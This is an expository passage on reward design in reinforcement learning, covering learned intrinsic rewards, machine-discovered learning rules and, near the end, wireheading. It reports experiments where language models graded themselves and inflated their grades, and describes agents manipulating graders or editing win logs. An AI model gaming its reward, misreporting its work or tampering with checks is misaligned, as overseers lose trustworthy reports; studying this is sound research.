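| Neither | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. A penalty of 0.04 per step worked best. Some other reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the animal didn't eat often enough. The penalty helped because the animal still had to learn that it must drink in order to eat. An animal that already understood its world would know this and wouldn't need the penalty.

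In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied how the best reward for an agent depends on its limits. Their agent was a simulated bird that searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the researchers could also reward it for actions it had not recently taken in its current position.

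In one version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes at least as much as planning two steps further. It did not help once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's.

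In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could not see a worm until it reached it:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 74.5 |
| Also remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird whose reward was exactly the designer's objective did far worse than one that moved at random. The best mixture of rewards weighted actions the bird hadn't taken recently almost seven times as heavily as eating. This bonus never faded, and it didn't need to, because the bird always had another worm to find.

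These results explain why a designer might give up the guarantee that potential functions provide. Even if a reward changes which policy is optimal, it can help a limited agent learn a better policy than it otherwise would.

### Learning the reward while the agent trains

Trying thousands of reward functions is practical only in very small worlds. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead improved the reward in small steps during the agent's life. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) built rewards from game points and used an evolutionary search to adjust them.

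Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, developed a version for agents that learn by adjusting their policy directly. It has an inner and an outer loop:

1. A neural network, which starts with random weights, assigns a learned reward to each action in each state.
2. The agent plays with its current policy.
3. In the inner loop, the software changes the policy to increase the sum of the task reward and the learned reward.
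4. In the outer loop, the software estimates how well the changed policy does by the task reward alone. It then adjusts the reward network in the direction that would have made this result better.
5. The process repeats with the new policy and the new learned reward.

The fourth step uses the chain rule from calculus:

effect of the learned reward on the task return = effect of the policy on the task return × effect of the learned reward on the policy

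Suppose that raising the learned reward for opening doors by 0.1 would make the agent 2 percentage points more likely to open one, and that each percentage point would add 3 to its average score. The change would add 6 to the average score, so the software raises the reward. If opening doors lowered the score, the software would reduce the reward.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with the change in score as the task reward. Agents with the learned reward did better than the same agents without it on every game, and by more than 10% relative to human scores on nine of them. The researchers tried several settings of the new method on each game and reported the best, but the ordinary agents used default settings, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit.

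They also tested five simulated robots that received their task reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward, which was available on every step, significantly improved the results for four of the robots and made them worse for the fifth. In another test, the policy was trained on only the learned reward, while the task reward continued to train the reward network. Three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. This is good evidence that the learned reward contained much of the information needed to learn the task.

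### Rewards that outlast the agent

In those experiments, the reward and the policy developed together in one agent. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead learned one reward over many agents' lifetimes. Each agent started with a random policy, learned from that reward for many episodes, and was then replaced by a new agent. An outer loop adjusted the learned reward to increase the total task reward over a whole lifetime. The reward network received the agent's full lifetime history as input, so the reward could depend on what the agent had already tried.

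In one world, a hidden goal stayed in the same place throughout an agent's life but moved between lives. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and to go straight back to it in later episodes. A count-based bonus also encouraged exploration but kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal. The learned reward came to favour new places because exploring had led to more task reward in earlier lives, not because anyone had programmed it to.

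In a harder world, the agent had to collect a key, which gave no reward itself, before it could open one of three boxes. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box. New agents trained with the learned reward explored almost as well as a hand-designed strategy.

The learned reward also helped agents that differed from those it had developed with, including agents with reversed controls, added diagonal moves or a different learning algorithm. Two methods that passed on a policy instead of a reward did poorly with reversed controls, because the old policy now moved the agent the wrong way. When the agents were unchanged, however, the better of these two methods outperformed the learned reward, because its agents could already move around.

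*How Should an Agent Practice?* (2019) applies the two loops to an agent that alternates between practice and real matches in Pong and Pac-Man. During practice, the agent learns from an intrinsic reward, which the software adjusts according to how the practice affected match performance. The agent can therefore benefit from practice that earns no points, but the software still needs the match scores to adjust the intrinsic reward.

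A reward that changes during training can also make learning unstable, and Bahrpeyma considers it an open problem how the speed of these changes affects stability.

### Learning rules discovered by machine

Related research leaves the reward unchanged and learns the rule an agent uses to learn from it. In the two-loop methods above, people wrote this rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) describes a program that discovered a rule in toy environments, along with its own alternative to value functions. The rule also worked on Atari games.

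*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale. Many agents played different games, and a single neural network determined how they all updated their policies after each piece of experience. The outer loop adjusted this network to increase the agents' reward. The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some of these concerned large rewards that were about to arrive, which suggests that the update rule included a learned way of dealing with delay.

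The researchers discovered one rule from 57 Atari games, then a second from those games and two other collections of tasks. They tested both on games not used in the discovery, including NetHack, and report that the rules generalised well. But a better learning rule does not change what counts as success. If the agent's reward in NetHack is its score, a better rule should make it better at scoring, and it might then learn to camp sooner.

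### Why the outer loop still needs wins

In the lifetime experiments, the outer loop changes the reward network in proportion to

task reward over the rest of the lifetime × effect of the learned reward on the policy

If only winning counts and no agent ever wins, the first factor and the product are both zero in every lifetime, so the learned reward stays as random as it was at the start. Searching through a list of rewards has the same problem, because all 3,240 candidates would tie at zero wins. Delayed reward therefore makes it hard to choose a reward as well as to choose moves.

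The experiments avoided this difficulty because their agents could reach the task reward. For the Atari tests, Zheng and colleagues chose games on which the ordinary agent already scored well, and Montezuma's Revenge was not among them. In the world with the key and boxes, some beginners presumably opened a box by luck, and the outer loop could learn from those cases over many lifetimes. NetHack would not provide such cases, because a beginner would not ascend by luck.

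Using NetHack's score in the outer loop would solve the shortage of reward, but the software would then search for whichever learned reward leads to the most points. If camping earns the most points, a reward for camping would be the correct solution to the problem as the designer set it.

A designer could also learn a reward in small dungeons that agents sometimes win and then use it in the full game. The results with reversed controls offer some support for this, but the goal and the objects stayed the same in those tests. Training in dungeons without Medusa would not have taught the reward to favour towels.

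The outer loop also takes a lot of computation because it learns from whole lifetimes. At the training speed assumed earlier, testing 3,240 rewards for one lifetime of a billion steps each would take almost 18 years on one processor. Zheng and colleagues reduced the computation by following the learned reward's effect through only a few policy changes and estimating the rest of the lifetime's return with a value function. That function also learns from the task reward, so it would predict zero in a game that no agent ever wins.

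### Wireheading

The situation in the argument's first premise can arise by accident, because training may teach an agent to wirehead, which means controlling its reward signal instead of doing the task. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. A wireheading agent interferes with how its reward is counted, as Motif's agents did when they hallucinated the Oracle. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, exploited a badly chosen reward, but the game counted its points correctly.

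The early work consisted of thought experiments. Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that an agent maximising reward would use the box to show itself high rewards, whereas an agent seeking knowledge of the real world would not, because false observations would teach it nothing. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed that an agent should treat rewards as evidence about what it ought to value, rather than as the thing to maximise. The agent would then gain nothing by faking a reward, provided it recognised the evidence as false.

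Africa and Ting tested the idea on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, solved simple arithmetic problems and summarised news articles in a sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true quality of the answer |
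| Honest | Yes | The true quality of the answer |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The effect was strongest for summaries, whose quality was measured by similarity to a reference summary. When Llama's own grade determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while quality stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, quality was about 0.20. The self-graded models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 on average, compared with 0.55 in the honest condition. Much of the overrating was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the rest came from using the grade as the reward.

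The self-graded models overrated themselves by only about 0.20 on film reviews, which have clear right answers. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to exaggerate its success at the same time.

The training method produced this result without any model having to plan it. The method compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards and reinforces whatever the model wrote when the reward was higher. If the average is 0.7 and the model gives itself 0.8 for a bad summary, training reinforces both the summary and the grade. Once every grade is 1, the average is also 1, so the difference is always zero and the model learns nothing more about writing summaries. Many small updates have then led to the useless constant reward described at the start of the argument. A model that judged this change by its present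 goals might have refused it, but the training method doesn't let the model reject updates.

The experiment is small, and inflating a grade is one of the simplest forms of wireheading. Separating the grade from the reward removed the extra inflation, but Africa and Ting warn that this may not prevent inflation in more capable models. A model that understands how people use its grades could inflate them to influence whether it is deployed, even if the grades don't affect its reward.

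If a second model does the grading, the agent cannot set its own grade directly, but it can still manipulate the grader. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish between exploiting a judge's blind spots and tampering with the tools, tests or logs people use to check the work. A language model that plays a game by writing code could do the first by describing a failed plan persuasively to the grader, or the second by editing the file where the software records a win. The designer therefore has to keep the check for a win out of the agent's reach, for example by running the game on a separate server where the agent can only press keys.
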